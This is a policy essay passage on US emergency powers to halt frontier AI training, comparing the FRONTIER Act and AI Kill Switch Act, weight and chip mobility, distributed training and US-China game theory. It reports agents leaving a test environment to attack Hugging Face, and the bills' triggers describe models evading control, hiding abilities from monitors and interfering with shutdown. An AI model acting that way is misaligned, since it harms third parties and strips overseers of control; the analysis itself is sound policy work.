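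The order lets officials examine a model but gives them no power to block it. It also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. If a test alarmed officials, they would have to rely on persuasion or the statutes above, and by then the developer would probably have finished the training. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works. On 9 September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked the president to publish the framework, which was still confidential (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

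The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves room for later laws.

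Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves, and reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start". If an auditor working under the accord found the equivalent of operators asleep at the controls, the auditor would report it to the company's own board, which would decide whether to stop training.

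### Two bills with an emergency power

On 23 July 2026, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let an official stop work on a frontier model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

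The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act differ most in what triggers them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official can act on a forecast. The Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident" to have already happened. This can be interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, a model hiding its actions or abilities from its monitors, or a loss of control.

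| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | Inference, user access or the whole system; no mention of training |
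| Duration | Up to 45 days at first, then up to 90, renewable on a new finding | No set end |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, also $1 million and ten years in prison | $20 million a day |
| Court review | Federal trial court in Washington, usually only after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Check on compliance | None in section 8 | Compulsory audit, inspection or other forensic review |

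Only the FRONTIER Act names development, which on any ordinary reading includes training. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that an unfinished model doesn't count yet. With 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run passes that mark after about 29 days. The government would answer that the bill covers any company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, and that a power over development would be nearly useless if it began only after development ended. By default, an order against an existing model also covers later models trained in substantial part on its weights or outputs, so officials could probably catch many successors.

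The Kill Switch Act might unintentionally let the government stop some training. The secretary could order a company to stop all inference of a particular model, which would seem to stop any reinforcement learning on that model. The order would not stop the company from pretraining a new model on the same chips. The bill also covers only companies that offer such models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it would not cover a developer that trained an enormous model and sold nothing.

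Neither trigger clearly covers the July attack. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that this was a structured test, and the government could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The FRONTIER Act's trigger has no such exclusion, but the July attack did minimal economic damage, so the secretary would have to rely, as Amodei does, on what a more capable version of the agents might do next.

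The Kill Switch Act is much stronger on compliance than the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to maintain the technical means of shutting their models down, and the secretary would have to verify that a company had obeyed an order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets penalties but doesn't require this verification. The FRONTIER Act would, however, require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. These organisations would have access to a developer's records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). They are the closest equivalent in either bill to the inspectors at a nuclear plant, and they would need a federal licence, though the developers would not.

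Officials would also need staff who could judge what the verifiers told them. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out. The nuclear commission had years of experience with reactors before it closed Peach Bottom, while the new under secretary for AI security would start with 180-day deadlines for writing the rules.

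The FRONTIER Act would also take away some powers. Section 8 would become the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who ignored it would be in the weakest of Jackson's three positions. As written, the clause would also block orders under the Kill Switch Act on those grounds, so Congress would have to reconcile the two. The bill creates no federal licence for training, and it would bar states from requiring developers to obtain certification or approval as a condition of training, where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.

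### The other proposals

Senate negotiators have considered a narrower power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that John Thune, the majority leader, has been working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power to give the government. A power to block releases would not cover training or internal use, and the July attack came from internal use.

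Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to impose the halt itself. Their legislation, which Klaassen and Frazier cite as a sign of lawmakers' alarm, would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. A statute has a legal advantage that supporters could stress more. A court can strike down an agency's order for poor reasoning, as Feldman did, but opponents of a statute would need a constitutional argument. This route is harder politically because a majority in both houses has to agree on the halt itself, whereas the emergency-power bills require them to agree only that someone should be able to order one.

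Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. A speed limit on using AI to improve AI would make companies wait before using a new model to work on its successor, and further rules would pace the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

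The waiting period restricts internal use, but a company could still train a successor during it with older models and human researchers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months. The legal version would seriously slow development if each wait delayed the next model, but companies would have a strong incentive to arrange their work so that it didn't.

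Others want a real halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei is closer to the safety advocates on the role of the states. He writes that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This position conflicts with the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law.

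None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) "this year", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Little time was left, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

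### Who would stop the official?

An official who can halt a company's work can abuse that power. The president can dismiss the secretary of commerce, and might use an emergency order to punish a company whose chief executive had annoyed him. Such a case is easy to imagine, since Basu calls Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a "MAGA bogeyman".

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad order could do damage for weeks before a court could review it. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the hearing officer, whom the secretary may choose, can take until 10 April to decide. The order lapses by 15 April unless a final one replaces it. Until then, no court may review it except on a claim that the section or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company whose only objection was that the secretary had the facts wrong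 would have to wait, whereas the drilling companies got their injunction fifteen days after they sued.

Supporters can point to real safeguards. The secretary must prove the case at the hearing, must send the order to Congress within three days, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Their strongest reply, though, is that companies are already exposed to arbitrary orders. Officials without a suitable statute improvise with laws written for other purposes, such as export control, which have no trigger or end date designed for a dangerous model. A company might reasonably prefer section 8, but the section's exclusivity clause protects companies less than it seems to, because an official could always give a different reason for an order, such as espionage.

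Regulatory capture would more likely produce a regulator that grows close to the companies and never uses its power. Some critics also expect large developers to turn the rules against small ones, but the FRONTIER Act's verification duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the heaviest costs would fall on the largest companies. The Act's sponsors have a weaker answer to the concern that a regulator would fail to act. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even though it had licences, inspectors and a forecast of fifteen more crashes.

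Drafters could do more about vague triggers than about any other objection. The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss of control includes a model pursuing, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers an agent that cheats on a customer's programming task, which is an everyday nuisance. The requirement that an order be proportionate would then be almost the only limit on the power. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, since "imminent" usually suggests that harm is near, but the bill requires only that the risk be present or impending. A company would surely challenge both definitions in court, and might also argue that its code is protected speech.

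More precise triggers would help, but nobody can list every way in which a future model might be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act contains a partial solution. If the secretary has published methods for assessing a risk, he must normally apply them before making the finding that a final order requires. The section does not oblige him to publish any, but publishing clear tests in advance would give companies fair warning and judges something to check.

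## Can AI work move out of reach in a way that a mine or factory cannot?

An emergency power to halt work has little effect if the company can continue outside the government's jurisdiction. The owner of an American gold mine could not avoid Order L-208 by moving the ore deposit to Mexico. An AI developer could send a finished model abroad within hours, but it would still need somewhere to train the next one. Whether a developer can escape a halt therefore depends on which part of the work it has to move.

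### People, code and weights

Researchers can fly abroad in a day, and they keep what they know even if a government orders a halt. But fairly few people can advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Governments can also restrict what their citizens do in other countries. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip-making in China, and several equipment makers pulled American staff off that work within days. Such a rule is less effective for the many frontier researchers who aren't American.

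Code takes minutes to copy. Some of the methods are in published papers, which nobody can take back, and the rest are company secrets that a departing researcher may remember. Even the training text, at roughly 60 terabytes for fifteen trillion tokens, can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 hours.

Weights are even easier to move. According to Barnett, the best openly available models are about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer on a one-gigabit connection. Some are now larger. According to *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 has about three trillion weights. These would take up 1.5 to 6 terabytes, depending on how precisely the file stores each number, and a drive holding them would still fit in a backpack.

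A developer can also move an unfinished model abroad. Developers regularly save snapshots of a run, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose all their work in a crash. For the 200-billion-weight model in the earlier example, a checkpoint would be about three terabytes, because it includes the training software's working numbers as well as the weights. If officials stopped that 26-day run on day 20, the developer could send the checkpoint abroad in under an hour. It would then need another 20,000 chips to complete the remaining six days of training.

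### Renting chips abroad, or moving them

The quickest way to get those chips is to rent them. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip most AI developers use, and the number could reach millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Few places have that many linked together and idle, since large customers usually book them long in advance. A halted company could also try public supercomputers. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes pretraining a model with about a trillion weights on shared European machines, which engineers had considered unfeasible. But public bodies own these machines and might not want to rescue a company that another government had just halted.

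Governments know little about who rents computing power from cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that the United States does not cap how much computing Chinese customers can use remotely, and that cloud companies don't publish the amount. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing unless providers check their customers' identities. Without such checks, a halted American developer might also rent under another name. It could probably hide a small job that way, but a cloud company would notice an unfamiliar customer asking for 20,000 linked chips.

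Moving the chips is also slow, because a frontier run needs a building with enough power, cooling and fast connections for tens of thousands of them. A van can carry sixteen. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but too slow to help a company facing a 90-day halt. By contrast, Bitcoin miners could take their machines out of China because each machine works more or less alone.

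### The case that frontier training is heavy industry

People who think AI would be easier to halt than mining point first to its data centres. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Five American sites account for 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts.

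| Site | Owner | Power for computing | Capacity, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used older chip, that would match each site's mix of chips. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The figures are estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

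A data centre the size of Colossus 2 is too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff, who have no official powers, find data centres by searching commercial satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They then look up the building and air-quality permits. Epoch estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which implies about $47 billion for Colossus 2. A company with that much money invested in one building has a strong reason to obey an order to halt training.

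The supply chain is more concentrated than the sites. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, identify three points where a government could intervene: chip manufacturing, distribution, and customer access. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers, or to closing a chip plant in a way that other countries can confirm. They give the lowest grade for readiness to chips that securely report their own location.

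This argument is largely right for a halt inside the United States. Officials could send people to the dozen or so most important data centres in an afternoon. They would have to act quickly, though, because if Colossus 2 used every chip for one run, at the rate assumed in the earlier examples, it would pass the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

AI sites are harder to track outside the United States. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch often can't tell which developer is renting a site. Only three of the 86 sites it covered earlier in the year were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the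 limits of open sources rather than to an absence of building. A government can demand records from companies at home, but abroad it has to rely on methods closer to Epoch's, along with any intelligence its spies can gather.

### Training in many places at once

The heavy-industry argument also depends on a large training run needing a large site, where very fast links let the chips exchange corrections after every small step. Distributed training requires fewer exchanges.

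It begins with every site holding an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each site trains its copy alone for dozens or hundreds of steps, during which the copies drift apart. It then works out how far its weights have moved since the last exchange, compresses that difference and sends it off. The software averages the differences from all the sites and applies the average to the shared model:

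new weights = old weights − *a* × average of (old weights − each site's weights).

The factor *a* controls how far the shared model moves. If *a* is 1, the new model is the average of the copies. Every site then starts another round from the new weights.

A run that finished by March 2026 shows how well separate participants can train a model together over ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to twenty participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates with the others, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. To keep the exchanges short, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and carried the rest forward.

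The resulting model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, though it did worse on several tests. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly one two-hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Anyone with the right chips could join that run without approval, and at least seventy participants did so at some point. This could make enforcement difficult, but they all exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company, so officials could still have sent the company an order.

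Google researchers have also removed the need for every site to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. The system matched standard training on models of up to nine billion parameters, used about a hundredth of the bandwidth in one comparison, and worked with two generations of chips at once. In a simulation of constant hardware failures, eight separate groups of chips kept 88% of their capacity doing useful work, against 58% for a conventional run. The researchers designed the system to cope with broken chips, but a run built this way could also continue, more slowly, after officials switched off one of its sites.

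It is uncertain how much efficiency a training run loses when it is split among sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier results in which splitting a run among eight sites was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Google's more recent tests showed no clear loss with eight sites. Epoch extrapolates that a run split among 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one, but this is a guess about a scale far beyond these experiments.

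*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. A group of 16 would need about 500 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The organisers of a secret frontier run could link ten thousand such groups and do the equivalent in about three and a half months, assuming Epoch's guess of a sixfold loss in efficiency. They would have to buy $5 billion of chips and keep ten thousand locations secret. Each group would also have to hold the whole model while training it, which limits the model to about 80 billion weights.

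Splitting the model among the sites would avoid the memory limit. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports training a 100-billion-weight model this way on 48 single chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of chips housed together. The trial lasted two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. At its rate of 9,000 tokens a second, training on fifteen trillion tokens would take more than fifty years.

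Distributed training currently offers little help to a small group trying to evade a halt. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousand times less computing power than frontier runs. It did not expect them to catch up this decade, though they had been growing about twentyfold a year. Even a smaller run may become worrying as training methods improve.

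Large companies are a more immediate concern because they have large sites to combine. OpenAI and Google have already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), partly because it's hard to get enough power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Officials could find all twelve sites, but if four were in other countries, a national order would slow the run without ending it.

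### Chips and models that have already spread

By January 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One per cent of that computing power, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. A government might therefore track 99% of the chips and still miss enough for a large training run. Barnett writes that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that legal sales are rapidly increasing the number in smaller countries, while smugglers move others with no formal record.

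China makes some of its own chips, so it doesn't rely entirely on smuggling. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is equivalent to very roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100s, enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in four or five weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips. But Chinese production is still small, and fast memory is scarce. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of that memory. Restricting the narrow supply chain therefore remains a good way to limit how much computing power a rival can add, but it wouldn't remove the chips already in data centres.

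Open weights undermine the heavy-industry argument more than scattered chips do, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. Anyone who has downloaded a strong model can improve it with post-training, which can be much cheaper. The Covenant team used 14.8 billion tokens for post-training, little more than 1% of its pretraining total. Serious reinforcement learning costs far more, but it works well on scattered chips because each machine can produce its own attempts at a task using a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch, more than 800 machines contributed in this way to INTELLECT-2, a project that used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-weight model.

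A government can forbid its developers to release more weights, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to such a rule. They give their lowest grade to models that developers could publish without letting others retrain them. Officials who wanted to halt post-training everywhere would have to either give up on controlling the models already in circulation or search for very small groups of chips.

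### Why nobody can prove a deletion

A company ordered to destroy a dangerous model could delete it in front of inspectors, but that would prove only that one copy was gone. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and no test can show that the company has no other copies.

Normal training produces many copies of a model's weights, because many sets of chips hold them during a run and the developer saves one checkpoint after another. Barnett thinks tamper-proof logs could not account for every copy. Someone might also reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, which would be easier for the developer than for a thief because the developer has the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Inspectors have a similar difficulty with hidden weapons, but a stockpile takes up space and its owner can't double it overnight.

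A late order therefore does more harm in AI than it did in mining. Closing a gold mine a week late allowed another week of gold production, but stopping a training run a week after it finishes leaves a model that may exist permanently. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a one-terabyte model, so someone could still run a hidden copy under even the strict limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A developer given the sixty days that Order L-208 allowed mine owners could complete the 26-day run in the earlier example twice.

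A government may still accept less than proof that its own companies have no hidden copy of a model, since prosecutors can threaten executives with prison and employees can report a copy. A hidden model can also do only limited work on sixteen chips, and running tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, takes far more. Rival governments are harder to reassure because neither can question the other's engineers, so they would have good reason to agree on a halt before either had trained the model they feared.

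### What officials could reach on the first day

| Part of the work | Time needed to move it abroad | What a national order could do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Up to two years to build a replacement | Stop the work, if the law allows |
| Chips not yet sold | Days, by air | Block domestic sales and exports |
| Rented computing abroad | Hours to start, if enough linked chips are free | Bind companies based at home, but not foreign owners |
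| Researchers | A day | Bind their employers, and citizens to some extent |
| Private weights and checkpoints | Minutes to hours | Forbid copying or export, without being able to confirm it |
| Published weights and methods | Already abroad | Almost nothing |

The gold halt depended on the ore staying in place, and frontier pretraining still depends on fixed buildings. The mobility of AI work is therefore little reason to think the United States couldn't stop pretraining on its own territory for ninety days. It is a much stronger reason not to rely on a national order to halt post-training, withdraw an existing model, or stop a company with enough chips in another country. An order to halt training should also forbid the transfer of checkpoints, since a developer could send one abroad before inspectors arrived.

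## Does national security argue for stopping AI training or for continuing it?

An order to stop AI training in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and American officials usually cite this as a national security reason not to issue one. In both world wars, by contrast, national security was the reason for halting civilian work. Garfield closed factories in 1918 so that coal could reach the ships, and in 1942 the War Production Board halted work at car plants and gold mines to free up their metal, machinery and workers.

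During the Second World War, national security favoured halting some civilian work because it competed with the war effort for supplies and because stopping it gave the enemy no advantage. Officials in Washington did not worry, for example, that Germany would pull ahead in gold mining. Officials who oppose an AI halt see AI models as a source of military power, so they consider stopping production of them more like closing an aircraft factory.

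This difference seriously weakens the analogy. Pressure from the War Department made the order against the gold mines much stricter, whereas advocates of an AI halt would start with security officials opposed to them.

The wartime reason for halting an industry, to free its resources for the government, could apply to AI in one case. A government that decided to build advanced AI itself might stop private training runs to free their chips and engineers. Training would then continue under government control.

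### Who says a halt would help China

On 11 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump rejected the idea two days later in Doonbeg, Ireland, telling reporters that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He allowed that guardrails were possible, but complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar 2026) also attributes his refusal to the contest with China.

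Trump was claiming both that the prize is enormous and that the danger isn't real. His adviser David Sacks emphasized the second claim. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks didn't object to companies slowing down on their own, but he didn't want them to ask the government for anything in return.

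Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Others making the case to Congress have focused on chips. On 11 June, Feith (2026), a former national security official, told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably decide the competition and that China's best chips were falling further behind America's. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

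Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also wants to slow down, but he rejected a general pause on 30 November. His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, he wrote on 6 December that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. He thought such a pause was worth attempting, though very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, stresses that it would have to include China.

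Amodei's argument depends mostly on the existence of a rival. The benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely would be equally good reasons to oppose a global pause, yet he would accept one. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since a pause in America alone would hurt his company and controls on chip exports to China hurt its competitors. That interest is a reason to check his argument.

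### A game for two countries

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to halt training or continue. All the numbers here are invented.

A country that continues training gains 2 from new products and science. If the other country halts, the one that continues gains another 4 from its lead, and the one that halted loses 4. Training also creates a danger that would hurt both countries equally, such as a model that escapes control. The expected harm to each country is *D* whether one country trains or both do, because one country's training is enough to create all of the danger.

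| What the countries do | A's payoff if *D* is 3 | A's payoff if *D* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| A continues, B halts | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 + 4 − 10 = −4 |
| A halts, B continues | −4 − 3 = −7 | −4 − 10 = −14 |
| Both continue | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 10 = −8 |

With the danger set at 3, A does better by continuing, whether B halts (3 rather than 0) or continues (−1 rather than −7). The same is true for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma: both continue and get −1, although both would get 0 if they halted together. A treaty to halt would make both countries better off, but each would gain by breaking it, so it would need penalties as well as inspections. If the danger is below 2, a treaty would achieve nothing, because both countries do better when both continue than when both halt.

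When the danger lowers A's payoff by 10, A no longer wants to continue alone. If B has halted, A gets 0 by halting too and −4 by continuing. But if B continues, A still does better by continuing, because it faces the danger either way and would also lose the lead by halting. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, and both countries can end up continuing, the worse outcome for both, because neither trusts the other to stop.

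How much trust they need depends on the danger. Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B has really halted. If A halts, it expects (1 − *q*) × (−4 − *D*). If A continues, it expects *q* × (6 − *D*) + (1 − *q*) × (2 − *D*). Halting is better when

*q* × *D* > 6,

where 6 is the benefit of continuing plus the value of the lead. With a danger of 10, A should halt if it is more than 60% sure of B. With a danger of 20, 30% is enough. With a danger of 6 or less, even complete certainty about B isn't.

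The formula helps clarify who disagrees about what. Trump's remarks in Doonbeg imply that *D* is close to zero, and if he is right, no inspection scheme should change his mind. Only evidence about the danger would answer him. Amodei's statement of 6 December only makes sense if *D* is large and the problem is *q*, so better inspections would answer his concern.

Both governments also have to think the danger is large. If Washington put it at 10 and Beijing at 3, Beijing would keep training even if it were certain the Americans had stopped. Washington would know this and keep training too.

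Assuming that one country's training creates the whole danger weakens the case for a unilateral halt, because the danger then remains as long as the rival keeps training. This is a strong assumption, since two countries racing each other may take more risks than one working alone. If A's own training adds enough to the danger, A should halt even while B continues. People who favour stopping alone have to believe something like this, or expect their example to persuade the rival.

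A joint halt would leave the United States ahead, which gives China a reason to refuse. But if Feith is right that Chinese chips are falling further behind, China might do better to accept a halt while its models are still close to American ones. The country that expects to gain ground has more reason to delay a halt, and some people in each government expect their own country to gain ground.

### How many days the lead is worth

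In the game, a country either keeps its lead or loses it, but an emergency order lasts a limited number of days. If the halt is shorter than the American lead, the United States might still be ahead when it ends.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That estimate was rough and is now a year old, so it's worth also considering a lead of about three months.

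Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days and the final order after it 90 days, for a total of 135 days before any renewal. If the lead is *L* days, the halt lasts *H* days, and the rival makes *s* days' worth of its usual progress each day, the lead at the end is *L* − *s* × *H* days. The table counts six months as 180 days. The 90-day lead and the rival's half pace are hypothetical.

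| Length of halt | 90-day lead, rival at full pace | 90-day lead, rival at half pace | 180-day lead, rival at full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 45 days left | 68 days left | 135 days left |
| 90 days | Nothing left | 45 days left | 90 days left |
| 135 days | Rival 45 days ahead | 23 days left | 45 days left |

A provisional order wouldn't give China the lead in any column of the table. A final order following it might, if the American lead is only three months and Chinese developers kept up their pace. They might slow down, because following is easier than leading. A developer can train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which stops helping once no stronger model is available. Since a halt on training leaves existing American models on sale, Chinese companies could probably catch up by distillation, but they would have to pass the Americans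 by their own efforts. The "45 days ahead" is therefore the least believable entry in the table.

Outsiders who estimate the lag from public models also miss what companies haven't released. The model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype. If American developers have other internal models that beat their public ones, their lead is longer than it looks. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Neither government can be sure how capable the other country's best model is, so each is likely to plan for the worst case.

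Measuring the lead in days also leaves out computing power. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that wants tighter chip controls, says that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If so, American developers could resume after a 90-day halt with about five times China's computing power, and they might soon recover lost ground. It is somewhat hard to argue both that chips will decide the race and that a 90-day halt would lose it.

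Their best answer is that the nearest Chinese developer was only about six months behind in 2025, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, despite the chip gap. They could add that losing ninety days in 2027 might mean losing more progress than it would have in 2025. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But this acceleration also increases the danger, and it is one of the two reasons Amodei gives for wanting to slow down. The other is the attack on Hugging Face.

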